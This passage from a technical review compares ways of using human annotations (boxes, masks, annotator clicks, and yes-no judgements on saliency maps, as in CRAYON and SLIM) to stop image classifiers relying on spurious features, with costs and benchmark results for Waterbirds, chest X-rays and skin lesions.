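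The energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and the EPG score for every kind of network on both datasets. The L1 loss did best on intersection over union, which is higher when a map fills the box. These results are unsurprising because each loss did best on the measure closest to what it optimises. A fairer test used the masks that exist for part of the VOC test set. A larger share of the saliency inside the box fell on the object itself after training with the energy loss than with the L1 loss, although neither loss had used a mask.

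A few boxes were enough to shift the saliency. Boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 images) raised the EPG score by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3. At 7 seconds per box and 2.8 objects per image, drawing those boxes would take about eight minutes. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. When only a few images have boxes, the box loss is zero on most of the training set, so Rao and colleagues raised λ to compensate, multiplying it by 100 in the Waterbirds experiment.

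They then enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, and tested the networks against the original boxes. Results with the energy loss hardly changed, while those with the L1 loss got steadily worse. If the 50% applies to both width and height, the largest boxes covered 2.25 times the original area. When annotators draw a box by dragging, they spend much of the time adjusting its sides, so a developer who uses the energy loss could probably tell them to skip this step.

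Improving saliency generally made classification worse, though some networks improved on both, the best by 7.2 points in EPG and 1.4 points in F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the VOC and COCO test images contain the same coincidences as the training images. A network that detects bicycles by the people riding them will do well on both sets, so making it ignore the people removes useful evidence.

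### Waterbirds-100

In every training image of Waterbirds-100%, the background matches the type of bird. Rao and colleagues, who call the dataset Waterbirds-100, took their version from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022). They used boxes for only a random 1% of the training images. If the training set has the usual size, that is about 48 boxes, or six minutes of work.

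They also kept only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water in the validation set, because its usual balanced backgrounds reveal information about the test set. Their results therefore involve no group labels and no images from the two missing groups, unlike most results for methods that infer the groups.

Rao and colleagues report that the B-cos network's worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. These figures are for waterbirds on land, but the paper's supplement, which gives all four groups, shows lower accuracy for landbirds on water, at 37.2% without boxes, 40.4% with the energy loss and 37.0% with the L1 loss. Worst-group accuracy usually means accuracy on whichever group scores lowest. By that definition, the energy loss improved it by 3.2 points instead of 12.7, and the L1 loss did not improve it.

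The next table gives the lower of the two averages for each network, depending on whether the loss used saliency at the input pixels or at the last convolutional layer:

| Network | No boxes | Energy, pixels | Energy, last layer | L1, pixels | L1, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 42.4% | 56.1% | 46.1% | 55.4% |
| X-DNN | 38.6% | 47.0% | 42.5% | 40.4% | 42.8% |
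| B-cos | 37.2% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 37.0% | 34.3% |

The energy loss helped in all six cases, but only the ordinary ResNet-50 with guidance at the last layer improved much. Each figure with boxes averages four runs, and some of the X-DNN results varied by ten points between runs. Even the best result, 56.1%, is only about six points above the 50% that guessing would give.

A second experiment shows more clearly that the boxes carry information. In this training set, the labels "waterbird" and "water" apply to the same images, so they don't indicate whether the task is to classify the bird or the background. Rao and colleagues retrained the B-cos network on the same images and labels, but with M marking everything *outside* the box. With the energy loss, its accuracy at classifying the background rose from 62.8% to 70.2% for landbirds on water and from 56.6% to 62.8% for waterbirds on land.

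Other kinds of information help more on this problem. Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set brought a network trained without minority images to 89.9%, but someone has to find minority images for that set first. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 83.0% on Waterbirds-100% for its method, SupER. The papers differ in networks and training, but a gap of about 27 points is too large for those differences alone to explain. Rao and colleagues did not test how much boxes on every Waterbirds image would narrow the gap.

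### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Saab and colleagues used the marked region more directly, without a saliency map. They trained a network to label every pixel, with pixels inside the box or mask as positive and all others as negative. They compared this with an ordinary classifier that gets one label per image.

They measure AUROC, which is the same as the AUC in the GradMask and ActDiff experiments. It is the probability that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ill patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible score threshold.

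The first task was to detect a collapsed lung, with chest tubes as the spurious feature. Saab and colleagues calculated what they call *robust AUROC* using only the test images that break the correlation, which show ill patients without a tube or healthy patients with one. Suppose two such ill patients score 0.6 and 0.3, and three healthy ones score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The ill patient scores higher in two of the six pairs of ill and healthy patients, so the AUROC is 0.33. A value below 0.5 means that the network ranks these patients worse than chance, as a network that relies on tubes would.

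The second task was to tell melanomas from benign lesions in ISIC photographs. The training set strengthened the correlations between the diagnosis and seven spurious features, including hair, rulers and dark corners, and the test set reversed them.

| Labels and method | X-rays: all test images | X-rays: robust AUROC | Skin lesions: robust AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels, standard training | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
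| Image labels, JTT | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Image labels, GEORGE | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Boxes | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Masks | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

GEORGE estimates the groups by clustering the features of a first network, then applies group DRO. On the X-rays, boxes did clearly better than either method that estimates the groups, and masks did better still. AUROC on all test images hardly differs between the rows, so a developer looking only at that column would see no reason to pay for boxes or masks.

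Some of the advantage of boxes and masks over image labels may come from differences in the networks and their training. The ordinary classifier was a ResNet-50, while the box and mask models shared a larger network designed to label pixels and were trained on images with extra variation added. The comparison between boxes and masks is cleaner because only the shape of the marked region differs.

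On skin lesions, boxes did no better than image labels, because the difference between 0.31 and 0.36 is within the variation between runs. Saab and colleagues inspected the images and found that the boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the masks did, and therefore overlapped much more with all the spurious features. Geometry accounts for an excess of this size. A box around a circle has 27% more area than the circle, and a box around a diagonal oval twice as long as it is wide has 59% more area than the oval.

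### Why a tighter region weakens the link

Saab and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let γ be the share of the marked region that is truly abnormal, and w the share of the normal pixels that the spurious feature covers. They assume that the spurious feature and the abnormality never overlap, and that a normal pixel is equally likely to be spurious inside and outside the marked region. The share of spurious pixels in the marked region is then

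$$w\,(1 - \gamma)$$

With an exact outline, γ is 1 and no spurious pixel gets a positive label. An image label counts as marking the whole image, including the entire chest tube.

They illustrate this with artificial images of 40 by 40 pixels that contain an abnormal square 8 pixels wide and a more conspicuous spurious square 12 pixels wide. Here w is 144/1,536, or 0.094. Their formulas give the following values as the marked region shrinks:

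| Width of marked square | Share abnormal (γ) | Share spurious | Variance of pixel values | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (whole image) | 4% | 9.0% | 9.5 | 0.004 |
| 26 | 9% | 8.5% | 9.4 | 0.009 |
| 14 | 33% | 6.3% | 8.6 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 64% | 3.4% | 6.0 | 0.036 |
| 8 (exact) | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |

Saab and colleagues connect the measures in the last two columns to robustness. If the variance is low, the positive pixels resemble each other, and the network tends to learn similar features for all of them, whether or not the image contains the spurious feature. Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a pixel is spurious tells you about whether it is abnormal.

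Most of the drop in variance comes at the end of the tightening. When the region is 14 pixels wide, it covers less than an eighth of the image, but the variance has hardly fallen. The mutual information rises ninefold before it drops to zero. Saab and colleagues prove that it falls only once about 64% of the marked region is abnormal, and they expect at most a slight rise before that. They report a steady fall in their experiment, but the label on their plot suggests that they measured a different quantity, the information between the spurious feature and the marked region. Robust AUROC rose as the region tightened, so the variance seems a better guide than the mutual information.

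The variance also matches the results on real images. On the X-rays, it was 0.99 with image labels, 0.47 with boxes and 0.42 with masks, so boxes achieved 91% of the reduction that masks did. On the skin lesions, it was 1.28, 1.14 and 0.88, so boxes achieved only 35%. A developer could compute these variances from a few dozen images that have both a box and a mask before deciding which to buy, but two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule.

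### When the spurious feature overlaps the region

The argument fails without the assumption that the two regions are separate. Suppose the spurious feature covers a share q of the abnormal pixels. Its share of the marked region is then

$$\gamma q + (1 - \gamma)\,w$$

and an exact outline brings this to q instead of zero. If q is 30% and w is 9.4%, as above, the spurious share *rises* from 10% for the whole image to 30% for an exact outline. Hair that lies evenly across the skin has q equal to w, so its share stays the same however carefully the annotator draws.

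The skin lesion results show this pattern. Saab and colleagues compared the mask model's performance on images with and without each spurious feature. The gap was large for hair, which always overlapped the lesion; for gel bubbles, which overlapped it in about half of the images that had them; and for rulers, which overlapped it in about a fifth. The gap was smallest for dark corners, which hardly ever touch the lesion.

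Chest tubes overlap the marked region a little, because the tip sits in the pocket of air that the tube drains. Saab and colleagues suggest this is one reason the mask model scored only 0.82 on the images that break the correlation, compared with 0.93 on all test images. They also note that the rest of the tube shows where the collapsed lung is without touching it, and that the patients with tubes may have had more severe collapses, which are easier to see.

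Other ways of using a marked region have the same limit. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) uses an image generator to repaint everything outside the key region so that it resembles images from the hospital where the classifier will be used. It would not remove a hair across the lesion, because the hair is inside the region. The repainting improved results on Waterbirds, ISIC and chest X-rays, among other data, and clinicians can check the repainted images by eye.

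A box can also be too large to exclude anything. According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), many images in the ImageNet validation set have boxes that cover almost the whole picture. With such a box, the energy loss is close to −1 whatever the network highlights. Before paying for boxes, a developer should check how much of a typical image the object fills and whether the suspected feature lies on top of the object. If the feature does lie on the object, group labels are the better choice, since they do not depend on where the feature is.

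### Many boxes or few masks

Saab and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with smaller training sets. About half of the images in each set showed a collapsed lung and needed a box or mask, so the smallest set, with 600 images, needed about 300 boxes or masks.

| Training images | Boxes | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.654 | 0.656 |
| 1,100 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| 2,200 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| Full set | 0.720 | 0.820 |

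With 600 images, boxes worked as well as masks, and both were about 20 points above image labels on the full set. Boxes stopped improving at around 2,200 images, while masks gained another seven points after that. The extra precision of masks seems to help only once the network has enough examples to learn from it.

The best use of limited labelling time depends on how long the clinician takes to find the collapsed lung, which appears in about 2,200 of the training X-rays. If the clinician is labelling these images from scratch, a box takes one extra second and a mask takes 44, according to the click-cost model. Boxes on all 2,200 then add 37 minutes and give a robust AUROC of 0.72, while 300 masks add 3.7 hours and give 0.66. If the diagnosis is already on file and the clinician has to spend 30 seconds searching each image again, the 2,200 boxes take about 20 hours. The same time would be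 enough for about 940 masks, which should give roughly 0.74. That is within run-to-run variation of the 0.72 from boxes, so either format would be reasonable in that case.

Saab and colleagues also tested two ways to improve training when few masks are available. One method adds unlabelled X-rays and trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image. The other trains it to produce similar features for all positive pixels, which targets the variance directly. With 600 images, they raised robust AUROC from 0.656 to 0.679 and 0.697, respectively. With 2,200 images, both were slightly worse than plain training on masks, so these methods help mainly when masks are scarce.

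### Clicks left over from class labels

A single click is the loosest mark, and it costs nothing if annotators are already clicking on the images. Han and colleagues call data recorded this way *annotation by-products*. When they repeated the labelling of ImageNet, they saved every click position and the cursor's path. For COCO, where annotators drag an icon for each class onto the image, they saved where the icon landed, which was on the right object 92.3% of the time.

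They used only the final clicks and icon positions for training. The network gets an additional output h that has to predict where the annotator clicked:

$$\min_{f,g,h} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(X)),\, Y\big) + \lambda \, \| h(f(X)) - Z \|_{s1}$$

Here f(X) is the network's features for image X, g turns them into class scores, Y is the true class, and Z is the position of the click. The subscript s1 marks a distance that grows with the square of the error when the error is small and linearly when it is large. Predicting the click requires the features to contain some information about where the object is. Developers discard h after training.

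The clicks contain less information than their accuracy suggests. They land inside the object's box 82.9% of the time, but always clicking on the centre of the image would do so 83.9% of the time, because most ImageNet photographs have the object in the middle. In images where the centre is outside the box, 56.5% of the clicks land inside it. The clicks also tend to land towards the upper right of the object, perhaps because of how people move the cursor across a page of images.

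An extra task can improve a network even if its answers are meaningless. Han and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict random points. These are the results for a ResNet-50, in percent except for the gap, which is in percentage points:

| Test | No points | Random points | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Backgrounds Challenge gap (lower is better) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
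| Accuracy with objects moved | 31.9 | 31.5 | 33.5 |
| Accuracy with objects resized | 53.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Accuracy with objects rotated | 40.1 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

Random points also produced more than half of the improvement on the Backgrounds Challenge. The gain on moved objects depended on the real clicks, which makes sense because clicks give information about position. Across seven networks, clicks improved 12 of the 14 results on the Backgrounds Challenge and all results on moved, resized and rotated objects. The largest network, ViT-B, also gained 0.9 points in ordinary accuracy, and its gap fell from 6.4 to 5.6.

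Han and colleagues measured how much networks rely on objects that often appear together, such as a monitor and a keyboard, by erasing objects from COCO images. This reliance fell by about one point or less for most networks, and for some of them the drop was even smaller relative to random points.

Han and colleagues also compared clicks with published results for methods that need a mask on every image. On moved, resized and rotated objects, clicks raised the accuracy of ViT-B by 1.7, 0.5 and 0.3 points. RRR changed it by −0.1, 0.7 and 1.1 points, and GradMask by −0.4, 0.6 and −0.2. RobustViT, a method for vision transformers, raised it by 2.1, 3.4 and 3.6 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points. The comparison is rough because the mask methods started from a slightly weaker network. It suggests that free clicks can match some methods that use masks, which would take about 80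 seconds per image to draw.

None of these tests measures worst-group accuracy, and a gain of a point or two would do little for a classifier that fails on half of its worst group. But the clicks are worth saving whenever a project needs new class labels, because recovering them later would mean repeating the work. Han and colleagues warn that such records may reveal private information about the annotators and recommend asking for consent.

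## Yes-no judgements on where the model looks

A yes-no judgement records only whether the network was already looking in the right place, so it gives the training method less information than a box or mask, which shows where to look. Lee and colleagues add loss terms that reinforce approved saliency maps and move the network away from rejected ones. Xuan and colleagues use the judgements to pick a small set of images, then train on those in the ordinary way.

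### Two judgements per image

Lee and colleagues call their method CRAYON, short for "Correcting Reasoning with Annotations of Yes Or No". They train a ResNet-50 in the standard way, make a Grad-CAM map for each training image, and ask Mechanical Turk workers a yes-no question about it. For bird images, they ask whether the highlight is mainly on the bird. For the Backgrounds Challenge, they ask the same question but name the image's class, such as "fish" or "wheeled vehicle". For Biased CelebA, they ask whether the workers can tell if the person is smiling.

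Two people judge each image. The map counts as approved if both say yes and as rejected if both say no. If they disagree, CRAYON ignores the map but still includes the image in the ordinary prediction loss.

Suppose two workers judge each map, each is right 95% of the time, which is about the agreement rate in Xuan and colleagues' crowd study, and their errors are independent. Then 90% of the maps get two right answers, 9.5% get one right and one wrong, and 0.25% get two wrong. Discarding the maps on which the workers disagree, about a tenth of the total, reduces the error rate among the rest from 5% to 0.3%. The real error rate is probably higher, since some maps will mislead both workers.

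Judging all 4,795 Waterbirds images twice takes about 12 hours at 4.5 seconds per answer, which costs about $120 at $10 an hour. The training that follows takes less than five minutes on one graphics card. Lee and colleagues have released their judgements, code, networks and saliency maps, so a developer can try the method before paying for new judgements.

### One loss for approved maps and one for rejected maps

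Let M be the saliency map that the workers judged, and M′ the map of the network during the new training. CRAYON divides each map by its highest value, so both run from 0 to 1. Without this step, a network could lower the losses simply by making its whole map fainter. The losses for an approved and a rejected image are

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \sum_{h,w} M'_{hw}\,(1 - M_{hw}) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{irrel}} = \sum_{h,w} M'_{hw}\,M_{hw}$$

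where h and w are the row and column. The first penalises saliency where the approved map had little, and the second penalises saliency where the rejected map had a lot.

Suppose two photographs of gulls each consist of four cells, showing the bird's head, its body, water and sky. Workers approve the map of the first photograph and reject that of the second (all values invented):

| Map | Head | Body | Water | Sky | Loss |
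|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved map M** | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| New map: unchanged | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| New map: head only | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New map: mostly water | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| **Rejected map M** | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | |
| New map: unchanged | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| New map: bird | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| New map: sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

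In the first unchanged map, for example, the body adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the water adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The first loss, which Lee and colleagues describe as keeping the new map similar to the approved one, is zero when all the saliency sits at the approved map's peak. An exact copy of the approved map has a higher loss, so training tends to narrow the map. This avoids a problem with drawn masks, where a loss such as GRADIA's penalises a network for recognising a gull by its head alone.

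The loss also treats all of an approved map as correct. Workers say yes if the highlight is *mainly* on the bird, so an approved map could have a value of 0.5 on the water. One unit of saliency on the water would then add 0.5 to the loss, while one unit on the gull's body would add 0.6.

For the rejected image, the loss from the yes-no judgement is the same whether the model shifts to looking at the bird or the sky, so any preference for the bird must come from the prediction loss or from what the network learns from approved maps of other images.

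The full loss adds the averages of both terms to the prediction loss:

$$L = \sum_n L_{\text{pred},n} + \frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{n \in R} L_{\text{rel},n} + \frac{\beta}{|I|}\sum_{n \in I} L_{\text{irrel},n}$$

R is the set of images with approved maps, and I is the set with rejected maps. On Waterbirds, α is 10 million and β is 200,000. Even if workers had approved all 4,795 maps, each would have a weight of about 2,100 in this formula, compared with 1 for the image's prediction loss. That is far from Ross and colleagues' advice to keep the penalty about as large as the prediction loss. The released training scripts are therefore a better starting point for implementing CRAYON than the formula.

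On Waterbirds, results were stable for α between 5 and 50 million and for β between 2,000 and 500,000. Lee and colleagues chose the weights by performance on the training data. They do not specify whether this means average accuracy, which needs only class labels, or worst-group accuracy, which would need a group label for every training image.

### Approved maps do most of the work

CRAYON raised worst-group accuracy from 28.4% to 72.3% on Waterbirds and from 32.6% to 83.3% on Biased CelebA. To find out which answers mattered, Lee and colleagues set α or β to zero. The gap in the last column, in percentage points, measures reliance on the background:

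| Losses used | Waterbirds: worst group | Biased CelebA: worst group | Backgrounds Challenge: gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72.3% | 83.3% | 8.5 |
| Approved maps only | 67.4% | 77.5% | 8.7 |
| Rejected maps only | 46.6% | 67.3% | 11.9 |
| Neither | 22.5% | 37.8% | 12.9 |

The last row is standard training for more epochs, so longer training does not explain the gains. On Waterbirds, using only the approved maps gave 90% of the improvement over that row, and using only the rejected maps gave about half.

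Rejected maps did better on the faces, where they gave almost two thirds of the improvement, possibly because a portrait has fewer wrong regions for the network to switch to. When the network stops using the hair, most of what remains is face, but when it stops using one patch of forest, it can start using another.

The ablation may understate how much rejected maps can help. β is 50 times smaller than α on both datasets, and Lee and colleagues set α to zero without reporting a new search for β. A larger β might have helped when no approved maps were available.

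### Fewer judgements and other networks

CRAYON also works with judgements on only some of the images. With a random 500 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.7% and a mean group accuracy of 83.6%. (The sentence in the paper reverses these two numbers, but the worst group cannot score above the mean.) Two judgements on each of these 500 images take 75 minutes. Judging the other 4,295 as well takes almost 11 more hours and adds 2.6 points.

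So few images may be enough partly because the formula divides by the number of maps. With a tenth of the maps, each counts ten times as much, and the total weight of the judgements stays the same. Lee and colleagues report similar trends on the other two datasets. For the Backgrounds Challenge, they collected judgements on only 4,500 of the 45,405 training images, and these reduced the gap from 13.0 to 8.5 points.

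The judgements can also correct a network that did not produce the maps. Lee and colleagues trained five ConvNeXt networks on each dataset and used the judged ResNet-50 maps as M, while M′ came from the ConvNeXt being trained:

| Dataset and measure | ConvNeXt before | ConvNeXt after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: worst group | 66.2% | 76.7% |
| Biased CelebA: worst group | 26.8% | 49.5% |
| Backgrounds Challenge: Mixed-Rand accuracy | 87.2% | 89.5% |
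| Backgrounds Challenge: gap | 5.9 | 5.6 |

This works because a judgement is partly about the image. If workers approved a highlight on a gull, the gull is there whichever network is used. But if a ConvNeXt relies on a different part of the background from the ResNet-50, no worker has rejected that part. This may be why the gain on Biased CelebA was less than half the original network's and left accuracy on the worst group at about the level of guessing.

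Settings may not transfer between models as easily as judgements do. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which steers vision transformers away from spurious features, reports that RRR needed separate tuning for each model and was sensitive to it. GradMask's results varied substantially with small changes in the learning rate. Like CRAYON, both methods penalise saliency in the wrong place, so a developer who moves CRAYON to a new type of network should allow time to retune α and β.

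### SLIM: one question per cluster

A random sample can include many near-identical cases, such as twenty gull images whose maps all highlight the sea. SLIM looks for such cases first and has a person judge only one of them.

It starts with a network trained in the standard way. For each image, it takes the network's features F and its Grad-CAM map A, and multiplies them position by position. Suppose two similar photographs both have a beak feature of 0.9 where the bird is and a ripple feature of 0.8 where the water is. Their features are identical, but the network looks at the bird in one and at the water in the other:

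| | Attention on bird, water | Beak × attention | Ripples × attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Second photograph | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

After the multiplication, the two photographs are far apart. A program called UMAP then places all the images on a plane, with those that have similar weighted features close together. Xuan and colleagues call this plane the *attention space*. They found that neighbours in it had much more similar attention maps than neighbours in the space of ordinary features.

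SLIM divides the plane into one cluster for each judgement the developer can afford. A person judges the image nearest the centre of each cluster, and SLIM then estimates the answers for neighbouring images. Xuan and colleagues gave their annotators two descriptions of the highlighted region, one of which was "some part of" the class the network had predicted.

Each answer stands for about 40 images on Waterbirds (120 judgements) and about 800 on CelebA (200 judgements), so a mistake matters much more than in CRAYON. If six of the 120 Waterbirds answers (5%) were wrong, about 240 training images would get the wrong label. Asking a second person about the same 120 images would take only nine more minutes, and a developer could remove the clusters on which the two people disagree.

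*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) also spreads human feedback to visually similar images, but for networks that label every pixel. The feedback consists of a user's corrections where a prediction fails. The paper reports consistent gains on standard benchmarks, but also that the method still needs validation at scale and extension to other tasks. It therefore supports the general idea of spreading feedback more than its use in classifiers.

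### Building the balanced subset

SLIM then drops every image whose answer, given or estimated, is "no". The next step treats the highlighted part of an image as the core feature and everything else as the environment, so an image with a wrong map would be split incorrectly. If the map highlights the water, for example, the bird would count as environment.

For the remaining images, SLIM clusters the core features (weighted by A) and the environment features (weighted by the inverse of A) separately. On Waterbirds it uses two core clusters and three environment clusters, so there are up to six subgroups. It then draws N images in total, with the number from core cluster c and environment e given by

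$$n_{c,e} = N \cdot \frac{1/\rho_c}{\sum_{c'} 1/\rho_{c'}} \cdot \frac{1/\rho_{c,e}}{\sum_{e'} 1/\rho_{c,e'}}$$

where ρ is the average distance within a cluster or subgroup, which is small if its images are similar. Suppose N is 480 and the two core clusters are equally compact, so each contributes 240 images. If the three environments in one of them have average distances of 1, 1 and 2, they contribute 96, 96 and 48 images. The number of images in a subgroup does not appear in the formula, so a rare combination can get as large a share as a common one.

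Nobody has to name the clusters. On Waterbirds, the environment clusters that Xuan and colleagues show include forests and oceans. On CelebA, one cluster contained people with glasses and another contained white people, although the benchmark's spurious feature is gender. SLIM can balance features that nobody thought to list, but it may miss the most important one.

The last step has two versions. One draws the subset from the training set and trains a network on it in the standard way. The other draws it from the validation set and retrains only the last layer, as DFR does. In Xuan and colleagues' released code, the labelling takes place in a notebook, so a developer using crowd workers would probably have to build the task page.

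### How many judgements SLIM needs

The training-set version gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Waterbirds: judgements | Accuracy | CelebA: judgements | Accuracy | ISIC: judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78.2% | 100 | 86.4% | 60 | 75.3% |
| 90 | 85.9% | 150 | 87.8% | 90 | 74.4% |
| 120 | 89.1% | 200 | 89.4% | 120 | 79.1% |
| 150 | 89.4% | 250 | 89.4% | 150 | 79.9% |
| 180 | 89.3% | 300 | 89.5% | 180 | 79.8% |

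Standard training gave 62.6% on Waterbirds, 47.7% on CelebA and 56.7% on ISIC. On Waterbirds, going from 60 to 120 judgements takes four and a half minutes and adds 11 points, but further judgements add almost nothing. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, yet the gains level off at 200 judgements. The number of judgements needed seems to depend on how many different patterns of attention the network has, rather than on dataset size.

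Developers can look for the right number of clusters before they hire anyone. On Waterbirds, Xuan and colleagues measured how similar the attention maps were within each cluster. Similarity rose with the number of clusters and levelled off at about 120, where accuracy also levelled off. Measuring similarity requires no human labels, but one dataset is weak evidence that this method will always find the right number.

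The validation-set version needed even fewer judgements. On Waterbirds, it reached 78.9% with ten judgements, though results varied widely between runs, and 91.0% with 40. The balanced backgrounds in that validation set probably help. But SLIM still reached 89.4% on CelebA, whose validation set is skewed, with 70 judgements, which take about five minutes.

The training-set version also improved results with other data and networks. On NICO, 40 judgements raised worst-group accuracy from 11.9% to 78.0%. With a vision transformer on Waterbirds, it rose from 85.5% to 92.1%. The gain was smallest on FMoW, a collection of satellite images, where it rose from 32.3% to 37.4%.

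Balancing lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 91.7% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 90.1% on CelebA, but raised it on ISIC and NICO.

#### Did the network look somewhere else?

Xuan and colleagues also tested whether SLIM had moved the network's attention, using a score called adjusted intersection over union (AIoU). It compares how well the saliency maps for the correct class y and for any other class y′ overlap the box around the object:

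$$\text{AIoU} = \frac{\text{IoU}(M_y, B)}{\text{IoU}(M_y, B) + \max_{y' \neq y} \text{IoU}(M_{y'}, B)}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the maps for the correct and wrong classes overlap the bird equally well. In the worst group of Waterbirds, the score rose from 0.25, where the wrong class's map overlaps the bird three times as well as the correct one's, to 0.53, where the two are nearly equal. SLIM therefore removed a strong bias towards the wrong class, but the score does not show that the network relies only on the bird. Any errors in Grad-CAM could also affect both the score and the maps that SLIM used to choose the images.

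### Subset size and the labels used to tune it

The size of the subset mattered a great deal on Waterbirds:

| Share of the set used | Training-set version | Validation-set version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| 12% | 82.3% | 87.6% |
| 15% | 83.5% | 86.8% |

Going from 10% to 12% adds 96 training images and lowers worst-group accuracy by almost seven points. The averages over five runs varied by 0.6 points at 10% and 1.3 points at 12%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The training-set version was much less sensitive on the other datasets, where accuracy varied by half a point on CelebA and 1.7 points on ISIC across four sizes.

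Xuan and colleagues explain that the best subset size depends on the size of the subgroups, because a subset should sample each subgroup well without drawing too many redundant images. This makes sense for Waterbirds but does not predict the peak at 10%. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so without repeats, a subset with equal numbers from the four true groups can have at most 224 images, or 4.7% of the training set. By that reasoning, 5% should have worked best, but it was among the worst. A developer therefore cannot calculate the right size in advance and has to try several.

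The natural way to compare sizes is by worst-group accuracy, which needs group labels. Xuan and colleagues write that their comparison of sizes guided their choice. The result they list for 10% is identical to their main result, so the comparison appears to use the same test images. If so, the main result is somewhat inflated, because it is the best of several tries on those images. They based the ranges for other training settings on earlier methods, including group DRO, DFR and Correct-N-Contrast, which choose their settings with group-labelled validation images. They do not state which labels they used to choose SLIM's own settings.

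A realistic budget should include the group labels used for tuning. The 120 judgements take nine minutes, while group labels for the whole Waterbirds validation set take 98 minutes. A smaller tuning set may be enough, since Just Train Twice worked about as well with 120 group labels, which take ten minutes. Nobody has shown that this holds for SLIM. If it does, the total would be 19 minutes, about twice as long as the judgements alone.

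The teams that developed these methods reported all these accuracies, and neither team tested the other's method. Xuan and colleagues list CRAYON as needing a judgement on every training image, but Lee and colleagues' result with 500 images contradicts this. An independent test of SLIM would be especially useful if it chose the subset size on separate images, as a developer with new data will have to do.

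### What a yes or no leaves out

Both methods need some images where the network already looks at the right region. CRAYON gets most of its improvement from approved maps, and SLIM trains only on images whose maps it counts as approved. If a network almost never looks at the object, workers will reject nearly every map, leaving little for CRAYON to reinforce or SLIM to select. Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia classifier may be an example, since its saliency maps hardly overlapped the marked region. A developer can check for this problem by judging 50 random maps, which takes about four minutes. If few pass, boxes are a better choice because they show the right region in every image.

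A yes-no judgement also can't separate a spurious feature from an object it overlaps. When a smile classifier highlights a cheek with blond hair across it, a worker can see the smile and will say yes. CRAYON then reinforces the whole highlight, including the hair, and SLIM counts the hair as part of the core feature. An annotator drawing a mask could leave out the hair.

Some features do not occupy a separate region of the image. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that SLIM overlooks colour and lighting because saliency maps cannot easily separate them from the object. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add sensitivity to an object's size and position. They use microscope images of tissue in which the network has to detect cancer cells, with scanners and stains that differ between hospitals. Because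 the stain colours the cells themselves, an expert will approve a map that highlights the cells even if the network is responding to the shade of the stain.

Bender and colleagues also point out that a saliency map cannot highlight something that is absent. A network trained on ISIC, for example, could learn to call a lesion malignant when there is no coloured patch beside it. The map for such an image may well highlight the lesion instead, in which case the expert says yes. Bender and colleagues avoid this by asking people to judge an altered copy of the image rather than a heat map, since a copy can show a changed colour or a missing patch.

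## Judging neurons, concepts and generated images instead of training images

Annotators can also judge the parts of a trained network. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its last layer whether it was trained on five thousand images or five million, so the number of parts to judge doesn't grow with the training set. In the cost formula, N is then the number of parts, or the number of classes times a few features per class.

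Judging features instead of images saves the most labour on large datasets. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), workers judged whether each of five features per class was core or spurious, for 232 ImageNet classes, by looking at the five images that activated the feature most. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) covers all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious. If each pair takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), one worker could judge all 5,000 in 42 hours. A single yes-no judgement on each of the 1.28 million training images would take 1,600 hours, even at 4.5 seconds per image.

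One answer about a pair can then label many images. To test this, the researchers took the 260 images in the class that activated the feature most strongly and checked whether the heat maps still highlighted the same thing. They did for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the answers apply less reliably to other images for the features a developer wants to correct.

### CRAYON-Pruning: three patches per neuron

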